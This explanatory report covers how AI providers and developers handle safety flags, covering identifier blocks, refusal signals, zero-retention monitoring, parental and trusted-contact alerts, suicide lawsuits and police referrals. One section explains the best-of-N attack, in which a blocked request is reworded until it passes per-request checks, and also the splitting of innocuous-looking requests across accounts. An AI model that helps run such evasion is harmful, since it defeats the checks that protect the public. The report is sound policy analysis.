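Blocking a single code is the harshest step for the pupil, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. Even if the English teacher produced the assignment and the tutoring company agreed that the block was a mistake, the pupil would still be locked out. The company could issue a new code, but that would have much the same effect as letting the pupil open a new account, and OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from doing that.

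Cybersecurity blocks are easier to undo. OpenAI describes them as temporary, restricts a single user only after human review and warnings, and lets the developer ask for access back before the seven-day period ends. The danger of chemical weapons may justify a quicker block, but not an irreversible one.

### Why the code makes flags more accurate

Suppose the tutor has 100,000 pupils who each have ten conversations a week, and OpenAI's classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those conversations, as in the earlier example. OpenAI would then see 1,000 false flags a week. Without codes, it would see only that they all came from one customer, which would look like a serious problem.

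With codes, OpenAI can see how the flags are spread. If the mistakes are random, the number of pupils with at least two false flags in a week is about

100,000 × 45 × 0.001² = 4.5,

where 45 is the number of ways to choose two conversations out of ten. For three flags there are 120 ways, and the result is 100,000 × 120 × 0.001³ = 0.012, or one pupil every 80 weeks or so. A third flag on the same code in one week is therefore very unlikely to be bad luck.

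Repeated flags may still be mistaken, because errors aren't random. A pupil working on a murder mystery for a week-long assignment could trigger the same false flag every day. OpenAI can use the code to see that one person is behind the flags, but only someone who knows about the assignment can explain them.

OpenAI also says that user identifiers let it give developers more actionable feedback about violations. Without them, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation over one user's behaviour, so any application with individual accounts should send an identifier for each user.

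### What other providers return

Developers can also request moderation scores from a classifier. OpenAI can return scores for both the question and the answer along with the model's reply. The model still replies normally, so the tutoring company has to check the scores before showing the text to the pupil. A developer on OpenAI's forum pointed out in *New feature* that this protects developers from unwanted output but "doesn't protect you from OpenAI", whose own enforcement still applies.

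When a provider's filter stops an answer, the developer may learn the subject, the severity, or little more than that something failed.

| Where the model runs | What comes back | What the developer learns about the coffee question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An error code, or a response with no text | That a check stopped it, and sometimes which one |
| Anthropic, directly or through Amazon Bedrock | A "refusal" with a category and a short explanation | Which area of policy it touched |
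| Microsoft Azure | A content-filter result with a severity level per category | How severe the violence seemed |
| Google's Gemini API | A reason for the block, with likelihood ratings per category | How likely the text was to be harmful |

A flag's category is more useful than its severity or likelihood rating for explaining a refusal to the pupil. Severity helps the company decide which cases a person should read first. A likelihood rating, like OpenAI's moderation scores, doesn't measure danger.

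According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the category Anthropic gives for a refusal is empty when the refusal doesn't fit a named area, and developers should treat this as a normal result. The wording of the explanation can change, so their software should display it and not try to interpret it.

Developers can easily miss a refusal from Claude because it arrives as a successful response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that a refused request counts as a success in a batch of requests. Claude can also decline on its own, in text that looks like any other answer.

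If a developer has set up fallbacks and the first model declines a message, Anthropic sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so that the first model doesn't have to refuse each time. Only the first answer from the fallback model contains a marker for the switch, because no model declined the later messages. A tutor that checked only for the marker would label the first answer and leave the rest unlabelled. The developer should instead read the model's name from every response.

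Providers also differ in what they tell developers about a user's behaviour over time. As of 2025, Microsoft offered Azure customers an abuse score between 0 and 1 for each end user, along with the score's trend and a count of harmful requests in each category. Customers had to send user IDs and store the results in their own databases. Microsoft advised them to check the score against other information before slowing or suspending anyone's access.

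Microsoft's score lets the developer decide how to respond, whereas OpenAI makes that decision itself when it blocks an identifier. The score is better for the pupil, because the tutoring company can look up the assignment. OpenAI's approach is safer if the developer is careless or is itself misusing the model, because a score has no effect unless the developer acts on it.

Amazon mainly uses email. If AWS finds a possible violation on Bedrock, it may write to the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer is using the service, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. If that address belongs to someone who left the tutoring company last year, AWS might shut down the tutor over a question the company could have answered in one email.

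### What happens when a gateway sits in between

Providers use different names for the code, so a gateway has to relabel it. Vercel sends it to OpenAI and Meta as a safety identifier and to Anthropic as a user ID in the request's metadata. If a request fails with one provider and the gateway tries another, it sends the same code.

The code doesn't include past flags, however. If OpenAI has flagged the pupil three times and the gateway then switches to Anthropic, Anthropic receives a code it may never have seen before. Each provider sees only the requests it receives from the pupil, and only the developer can combine them.

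Long codes can also cause problems. In one request format, Vercel cuts off codes after 64 characters, while OpenAI accepts up to 128 for images. If a developer began every code with the same long label, the cut could remove the part that tells pupils apart. The whole school would then look to the provider like a single, very suspicious user.

### When a developer should tell the provider

The tutoring company also learns things that OpenAI can't see. A teacher might report that the tutor gave a pupil real instructions for a poison, or that it keeps refusing to discuss *Macbeth*. OpenAI could fix either problem for every application that uses the model, but only if someone reports it.

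In their public guidance, providers mostly ask developers to deal with misuse themselves. In *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic calls developers "a second line of defense" and expects them to hold the company accountable when its safety features fail. It also tells them to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the end users of any product that integrates Claude, so a pupil can break the rules of a company they have never heard of.

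EU law will make some reports compulsory. Article 26 of the AI Act applies to deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) of high-risk systems. A deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and stop using the system. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The EU postponed these duties this year, and for high-risk systems in education they now apply from December 2027.

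A school's report of a dangerous answer from an AI tutor may not reach OpenAI. Under the Act, the school is the deployer, and the tutoring company is the system's provider because it sells the tutor under its own name. OpenAI provides only the model inside the tutor. The school meets its duty towards the provider by reporting the answer to the tutoring company, and OpenAI learns of it only if the tutoring company passes the report on.

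Many tutors also fall outside Article 26. A tutor that evaluates what pupils have learned is likely to count as high-risk, but one that only answers questions probably doesn't. A flag alone would also rarely be a serious incident, because the definition requires actual harm or a breach of people's rights.

A developer should report to the provider whenever the model or its safety system was at fault, whether or not the law requires it. The provider usually needs only the request ID, the time and a description of the problem, not the user's name. If the model worked properly and only the user misbehaved, the developer can usually handle it alone. But the developer should tell the provider about a user who seems to be building a weapon, because the provider may be able to connect that request with others. Separate reporting rules apply to abuse images.

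### What zero data retention leaves undetected

Some businesses use AI under a zero data retention agreement, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because strict rules govern who may see their clients' information. The provider still checks each request as it arrives, but it can't compare requests later.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. This leaves room for an attack called best-of-N, in which someone rewords a blocked request until one version gets through. If each version has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

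1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

A provider could notice this without storing any text by counting refusals for each safety identifier. OpenAI appears to keep a similar count, since it may limit a user or an organisation once suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, even for customers with zero retention.

A count of flags doesn't help if every request looks harmless. Someone could ask for a program that maps a network on Monday, one that copies files on Tuesday and, from another account, one that deletes activity logs on Wednesday. An administrator might need any of these, and only a person or system that sees all three could suspect a break-in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen passwords and keys. A thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with what the real customer usually does.

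For this reason, Anthropic by default keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these models include Claude Fable 5.2 as of November 2026, though eligible business customers can temporarily use it with zero retention. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with OpenAI.

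Both providers are now building systems that look for patterns without the provider's staff reading the text. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it. Anthropic sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that the customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share them with OpenAI for an investigation or an appeal. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* gives 22 September as the start of the rollout.

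These systems let a customer's own staff judge flags. A bank's compliance officer knows which employees are paid to test the bank's defences, and can dismiss a false alarm that would puzzle an outsider. But the officer also works for the company that could lose access. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what happens if a customer wrongly dismisses a flag about a biological weapon, although Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic.

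Customers also have to take much of this on trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objected in September that neither company had explained how software can scan data the company says it can't see, and that neither had published its criteria for unsafe activity or an independent audit. It also asked whether a court hearing a lawsuit against the AI company could demand logs stored on a customer's servers.

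Privacy also has a drawback for the people flagged. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that stops AI agents when they may have misread their instructions, for example before they delete files. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users that when the monitor stops an agent under zero retention, the company can't give a detailed explanation and the chat can't resume. If the developer keeps no records either, nobody can check whether the flag was right.

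### Who owes the end user an explanation

The provider knows the reason for its decision and the developer knows the user, so neither can write a good explanation alone.

In practice, providers leave it to developers to tell users about a flag. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* told developers that they "must handle the response and provide appropriate user-facing messaging", but refusals then came without a reason. Anthropic has since added a category and explanation, so developers can now pass on a specific reason. When an agent is stopped, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* asks developers to show the available error information to the user or whoever is responsible for the task.

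This division of work is sensible, as long as the provider supplies a reason. A fourteen-year-old shouldn't get a message about chemical risk from a company they don't know. The tutor could write: "An automatic safety check stopped this answer. This sometimes happens with stories. You can change the question or ask your teacher for help." The tutoring company needs few details about the flag to write that. But if OpenAI blocks the pupil's code, the company needs to know which requests led to the block, or it can't tell the pupil or the parents what happened.

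If the tutor stores pupils' chats, it may count as a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act. A tutoring company that closed a pupil's account because of OpenAI's block might then owe the pupil a statement of reasons, including facts that only OpenAI has. A developer should therefore ask for a contract term that requires the model provider to supply those facts.

Appeals have the same problem. The pupil has no account with OpenAI and probably no request ID, which OpenAI asks people to include, if they have one, when they report a mistaken block. The developer has to appeal for the pupil, but has little reason to spend an afternoon on one pupil out of 100,000. Developers should therefore promise their users a way to ask for a review, and providers should make every block reversible.

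Privacy is a weak reason for a provider to withhold a flag from the developer. The developer usually has the conversation already, so a flag that lists the user's code, the time, the request ID and the category reveals little that the developer couldn't look up. Reports from developer to provider need more care, because they can attach a name or a school to text that the provider could link only to a code.

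### What an employer should see of an employee's flags

When a company buys AI accounts for its staff, it takes the developer's place. It knows who the employees are, is responsible for what they do with its data, and can discipline them.

OpenAI's monitor for agents can send an employer an alert with few details. According to OpenAI, the employee can open the findings, compare them with the agent's actions and sometimes let the agent continue. The owner of the company's workspace can have alerts sent to the company's own systems, but an ordinary administrator can't.

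Developers who build on OpenAI's models can receive similar alerts, which contain little more than a reference number. The developer uses that number to look up the request ID and one of four categories, such as a possibly unintended data transfer. OpenAI limits the reason for the alert to a "customer-safe" description, and leaves it empty under zero data retention. A developer who wants to know more has to check their organisation's own records.

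Employers have a strong claim to alerts like these. If an agent has deleted a customer database or a password has been stolen, the security team needs to know within minutes, and the employee may not have noticed. In the earlier case, an alert to the right administrator would also have kept roughly 70 employees from thinking they had each been suspended personally.

An alert about an agent can look like an accusation against the person who started the agent. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed, but a manager who sees an employee's name next to "data transfer" may miss that warning. The alert should go to a security team that can check what happened, and the employee should be able to see it and respond before it reaches their manager.

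Employers have a much weaker claim to flags about an employee's own life. People use work accounts to ask about depression, a violent partner or how to report their boss for fraud. If a self-harm flag went to their manager, many would stop asking, and some would have good reason to fear for their jobs. The system can offer the employee a helpline without telling the employer. An employer may see the total number of flags, but only for groups large enough that nobody can guess who was flagged.

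Employers should also tell staff in advance which flags the employer receives and who reads them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require something similar when an employer uses a high-risk AI system at work, and a system meant to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour generally counts as high-risk. The article could therefore apply to an employer that uses safety flags in performance reviews.

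## Telling parents, chosen contacts and schools

A parent, close friend or school counsellor may have a much stronger claim to be told about a self-harm flag than a manager, who has little reason to see an employee's. The user is the person in danger, and these people may be close enough to help. But an alert can frighten the user into silence, or reach a parent who is contributing to the user's distress.

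### Two lawsuits over repeated flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. They say the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI never stopped a conversation. A summary of the case by the law firm Tyson & Mendes also includes the allegation that OpenAI never notified the parents.

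OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

The parents' complaint also describes replies in which ChatGPT offered crisis resources, so the two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Much of the dispute is about whether a helpline number is enough when a user keeps coming back in a worse state.

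The last photograph Raine sent, which showed his preparations, reportedly scored 0 percent for self-harm, so a system that judged each message separately would have missed it. If the alleged scores are accurate, a weekly count of flags would have shown the danger growing for months, and even a strict 90 percent threshold would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to look at the account. But OpenAI had no system for alerting parents at the time. It launched one in September 2025, about a month after the family sued.

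In the second case, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after forming what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini. His father alleges, according to the Miami Herald, that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Google added that its models "are not perfect". The family's lawyer, quoted by Fortune (2026), called that an inadequate answer when people have died.

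The thirty-eight flags for "sensitive content" may not all have concerned self-harm, since that label can cover much more, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google read the chats. Google would also have needed someone to tell. A teenager's account may be linked to a parent's, but an adult's account usually has no contact unless the user has named one.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT are far from settling what companies owe. In January, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them coordinated, including the Raine case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law filed another three, one over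 the death of a 15-year-old.

### How OpenAI alerts parents

A parent can get an alert from ChatGPT only if the parent's account and the teenager's are linked. Either can invite the other, who has to accept. Alerts are then on by default. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time and that either side can end the link. If the teenager ends it, the parent is notified, but the alerts stop.

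When OpenAI's automated systems detect a possible self-harm risk, a small team of specially trained people reviews it. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include advice on getting support. It does not include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript even if the parent asks. Khan Academy, by contrast, lets parents read the flagged chat.

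Withholding the text protects some of the teenager's privacy, but the parent then can't tell whether "a serious self-harm concern" refers to a plan for tonight or to a poem that worried a reviewer. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes be wrong, and its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) argues that alerting a parent when there is no real danger is better than staying silent. That is reasonable if the parent responds with a calm conversation, as OpenAI advises. None of the descriptions of the alerts gives the share that are correct, so parents can't tell how worried to be.

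OpenAI has since added two more triggers. One is a pattern of behaviour that may point to disordered eating. Reviewers also assess these cases before anyone tells the parent. This trigger appeared on the help page between August and October 2026 and covers ordinary chats but not the coding and work tools.

The other, added in July 2026, is a ban for violent activity. OpenAI says in *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*, the German version of its announcement, that the alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion, general anger or abstract questions. The pupil's story about the poisoned coffee should therefore not trigger an alert. OpenAI presents the change as a way to tell parents that something serious has happened while respecting teenagers' privacy.

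Unlike the self-harm alert, the violence alert follows a decision to close the account, so it is only as reliable as that decision. On its current help page, OpenAI promises human review before a self-harm alert but warns that the process for account closures "may differ". If OpenAI closed an account by mistake, a parent would learn that their child had been banned over violence before the child could appeal. The page doesn't mention a second message to the parent if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI should send one, since the parent may remain suspicious after the ban is lifted.

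### Letting adults choose a contact

Adults can use a separate feature called Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if an automated system detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If they confirm the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a link to expert guidance.

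| | Parent alert over self-harm or eating | Parent alert over a violence ban | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts | The same | The user and the chosen adult |
| What triggers it | Reviewers find a serious concern | OpenAI closes the account | Reviewers find a serious self-harm concern |
| Does a person review it first? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
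| Does ChatGPT warn the user first? | OpenAI doesn't mention a warning | OpenAI doesn't mention a warning | Yes |
| Does the recipient see the chat? | No | No | No |

The advance warning is a good idea because someone who was writing song lyrics can tell their friend to expect a strange message, and someone who is in danger is encouraged to contact the friend before OpenAI does. But users can remove their contact at any time, so a person who doesn't want to be stopped could remove theirs before the reviewers finish reading. OpenAI doesn't explain whether that would cancel the alert.

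Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms. It also said it was building similar alerts for conversations with its AI. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, introduced a weekly email in 2025 that shows parents how long their child spent on the service and with which characters, but not what the child wrote. Later that year it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and shows a banner with helplines when a classifier detects a possible crisis.

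Every alert that reaches another person has to be set up beforehand, and few people do this. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. If teenagers and parents linked their ChatGPT accounts as rarely, then even if the system detected every teenager in danger, its alerts would not reach the parents of nine in ten of them. The families who link their accounts are probably also the ones who already talk about such things. An AI company could easily improve on this by asking every new user, adult or teenager, whether they want to name someone to be alerted, instead of leaving the option in the settings.

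### What the law requires when a user mentions suicide

The laws in nearly a dozen US states mostly require companies to tell users where to get help, not to tell anyone else about them. California's existing law is typical. As summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), it applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. This probably excludes a homework tutor, but the committee considers that ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify.

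The company must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

By that measure, both OpenAI and Google could argue that their chatbots did the main thing such a law requires, since each company says its chatbot referred the user to help many times. Hanson notes that none of the state laws sets a point at which the company must end the conversation. The laws also put companies under conflicting pressures, because spotting someone at risk means inferring their state of mind from what they write, and Washington treats that inference as protected health data and restricts its use.

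A California bill, AB 1988, would go further. The first time a user makes a credible statement about wanting to harm themselves or someone else, the chatbot would have to show a supportive warning and crisis contacts. If the user makes another such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a person has read the conversation and decided what to do. That person could end the pause, close the account or notify "appropriate contacts or authorities", depending on the company's published policy. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment or offer a diagnosis.

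How often would this interrupt people by mistake? The AI judge in the audit of the mental-health app Ash wrongly flagged about 0.8 percent of harmless conversations. If a companion chatbot did equally well and its errors were independent, a user with ten harmless conversations in three days would get at least two false flags with a probability of about

45 × 0.008² ≈ 0.3 percent.

With a million such users, about 3,000 would lose access every three days until a moderator reviewed their cases. For most of them, this would be a nuisance. The more serious worry is that a user in crisis at three in the morning would lose the only conversation they have. The bill would display the crisis line at that moment, which helps those willing to use it. In a case like the one the Raines describe, though, a pause could have led a moderator to read the conversation months before their son died.

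In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. If a user clearly states an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, a staff member would have to take over the conversation and promptly try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors and elderly users would have to provide these contacts when they register. The regulator circulated this draft for comment, so a company should check the details against the version it adopted.

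The Chinese draft solves the problem of having nobody to call, but only by removing the choice. Some people would enter a false number or avoid the service. A strict duty also gives companies a reason to monitor less closely. Lior warns in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that they might cut back if knowing about a danger makes them liable for it. A law that requires both detection and a response would limit that incentive, because failing to look for danger would itself be illegal.

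### What school software reports

Many US schools run monitoring software that is independent of the AI company. Gaggle, one of the best known, scans students' emails, documents and web searches for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, and alerts the school. It can also pick up what a student types into a chatbot on a school computer. A question to ChatGPT could therefore set off both OpenAI's checks and the school's, which would alert different people.

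The Space Coast Rocket's *13-Year-Old Arrested After Asking ChatGPT a Chilling Question at School* reports that a boy in Volusia County, Florida, asked ChatGPT during class how to kill his friend. Gaggle alerted the school's police officer, who confronted him shortly afterwards. The boy said he was "just trolling" his friend. Police arrested and handcuffed him, then took him to the county jail. The sheriff's office defended treating the message as a real threat until it knew otherwise, and some residents agreed, given Florida's history of school shootings.

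It was right to check the message, since nobody could know at first that it was a joke. But the software sent its alert straight to someone whose job includes making arrests, when a teacher or counsellor could have checked in a few minutes by taking the boy out of the classroom and asking him.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records in 2025. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

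If about a third of alerts are worth following up, that is well above the 10 percent threshold for a mild step, such as a quiet conversation with a counsellor, but below the 50 percent that might be required for an arrest. Schools should therefore send alerts to a counsellor or an administrator first, and involve the police if that person finds a reason to. For nights and holidays, when nobody at school is reading alerts, the school needs to name someone who will read them or tell families that nobody will.

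A response can be harsh without an arrest. The Associated Press also reported that Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 cases of students being taken to hospital for psychiatric examination without their consent. This may have saved some of the students' lives, but the figures don't show how many it saved or how many it frightened for no reason.

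There is little evidence that monitoring prevents suicides. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed school staff and others for a 2023 report. Some said the software had identified students in danger whom nobody would otherwise have noticed, but the researchers found very little data on how accurate it was or whether it improved students' health.

### When people expect an alert and stop talking

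People hide suicidal thoughts when they fear what the listener will do. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed such thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent mentioned practical consequences outside therapy, mainly being hospitalized against their will. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or they had some control over it.

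All 66 participants had hidden something, so the study can't show how common hiding is, and a chatbot is not a therapist. But a teenager who expects ChatGPT to contact a parent has a similar reason to keep quiet, and can more easily go elsewhere by opening a second account or using a chatbot that alerts nobody.

A well-known alert policy also leads some users to stop writing about how they feel, so they never trigger an alert and never see the helpline message. This harm is easy to overlook because these users aren't flagged.

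An experiment by Ford and colleagues (1997) gives some idea of the size of the effect. In it, 562 high-school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions for serious danger in another, and didn't mention it in a third. Of the students who heard the complete promise, 72 percent were willing to return to such a doctor, compared with 62 percent of those who heard the promise with exceptions and about 53 percent of those who heard no promise.

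Explaining the exceptions therefore put off some students, but fewer than saying nothing did. If chatbot users react similarly, a company should keep its alerts narrow and tell users clearly, before any crisis, what would trigger an alert. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, for example, the company could show a short notice that says, "We may contact your parent if our reviewers think your life is in danger. We will not send them your messages." A vague line about safety notifications leaves users to assume the worst about when alerts are sent and what they contain.

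An alert also has to help the person it concerns, and the evidence that chosen contacts can help is better than one might expect. King and colleagues (2019) followed up a trial in which 448 adolescents in hospital for suicide risk received either usual care alone or usual care plus a programme in which they nominated adults to support them. The researchers trained these adults and phoned them every week for three months. Over the next 11 to 14 years, 13 of the adolescents who received only usual care died, compared with 2 in the other group. The numbers are small, and the original trial found no clear effect on suicide attempts.

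ChatGPT's trusted contacts get only one message and a link, which is far less help than those adults got. OpenAI could offer them more, such as a phone line for advice or a follow-up message the next day.

### When the parent is the danger

Some teenagers are suicidal because of what happens at home. An alert to the wrong parent could lead to a beating, a confiscated phone or an order never to talk to anyone about the family.

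This is more common among flagged teenagers than among teenagers in general, because abuse itself raises the risk. Angelakis and colleagues (2020), who combined the results of many studies, found that young people who had suffered abuse had roughly two to three times the odds of attempting suicide. Suppose that 5 percent of teenagers have an abusive parent and that these teenagers are three times as likely as others to trigger a self-harm alert. The share of alerts that concern them would be

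(3 × 5) / (3 × 5 + 95) ≈ 14 percent,

or about one in seven. These numbers are only illustrative, and not every alert would go to the abusive parent. A teenager who is afraid of a parent may also refuse to link accounts, which is a good argument for leaving the choice to them. But a controlling parent can insist on the link, and will get a message if the teenager ends it.

Alerts can also reveal things that a young person has reason to hide. In *Hidden Harms*, a 2022 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29 percent of LGBTQ+ students said that school monitoring had outed them or another student they knew. OpenAI leaves the conversation out of its alerts, which gives some protection, but a parent can still demand to see the phone.

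OpenAI's reviewers are well placed to notice this danger because they read the conversation before deciding. If a teenager writes that their father hits them, the reviewers should not message the father. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe an exception for such cases, and it should. To give the company someone else to contact, it could let teenagers name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, without telling the linked parent who it is. If the teenager hasn't named anyone, the reviewers could have ChatGPT offer them a child-protection helpline, and in an emergency the reviewers could contact the authorities.

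## Telling the police about a threat of violence

When a user threatens someone else, an AI company usually can't find out whether the threat is real. The police can look up the user's record, check whether they own a gun and visit them at home. But a referral, in which the company reports a user to the police on its own initiative, can lead to an arrest over words the user never expected anyone to read. In 2025, OpenAI decided not to refer a user who later killed eight people. After Anthropic made a referral in September 2026, deputies arrested a woman who said she used Claude as a diary.

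### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a young Canadian's ChatGPT account. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the later lawsuits, cited in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and closed it. The company considered alerting the police but did not, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

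In February 2026 the account's owner killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025, the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The company had since loosened its criteria so staff could refer a user who had not discussed a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the same account.

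The attack came eight months after the ban, so it may well not have been imminent when the reviewers looked. They could have applied the old test correctly and still missed someone who went on to kill.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, which suggests that the work began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in use by then, OpenAI might have reported the account to the police in time by checking recent bans against them. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck recent cases it decided under the old one.

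The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, even though it has a system for spotting banned users who return. If a threat is real, a ban without a referral can be a bad response because the user learns that the company has noticed and the company can no longer monitor that account, while nobody who could step in knows about the danger.

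OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports. A victim's mother rejected the apology, according to CP24 (2026). Seven families sued that month, claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. Thirty more plaintiffs joined them in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

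British Columbia filed its own suit the same month. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The survivors also allege in their complaints that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part and says the investigators report to him. No court has tested these claims.

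The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If OpenAI is right, trained staff followed a rule that was too strict, and a looser rule would help. If the plaintiffs are right, the staff already considered the threat credible, and a looser rule wouldn't help as long as someone else could overrule them. The company would need to let its threat specialists make the final decision, or at least record who overruled them and why.

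Outsiders have had little evidence to judge this by. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the chats. It also went to court to challenge a demand for documents from the province's privacy commissioner, according to The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the chats unsealed. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, gives 8 December as the release date and says that tactical advice and instructions for making weapons will stay sealed.

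British Columbia argues that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. That depends on what the RCMP would have done with a report about a young person who had not yet attacked anyone, and on whether it would still have been following the case eight months later, so even the full chats won't show whether a referral would have saved anyone. OpenAI, which wants the cases heard in British Columbia, says they also concern local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation.

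### The arrest in Florida

Early on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right then. About 20 hours later, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) takes these details from press coverage of the arrest report. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, and its reviewers decided to alert the police.

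Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the sheriff, the woman later explained that she used AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison.

Anthropic had good reason to call the police. The user had named a target, a weapon and a time, and a reviewer could not have known whether she was only venting. If she had attacked the office the next day, Anthropic would have faced the same questions as OpenAI.

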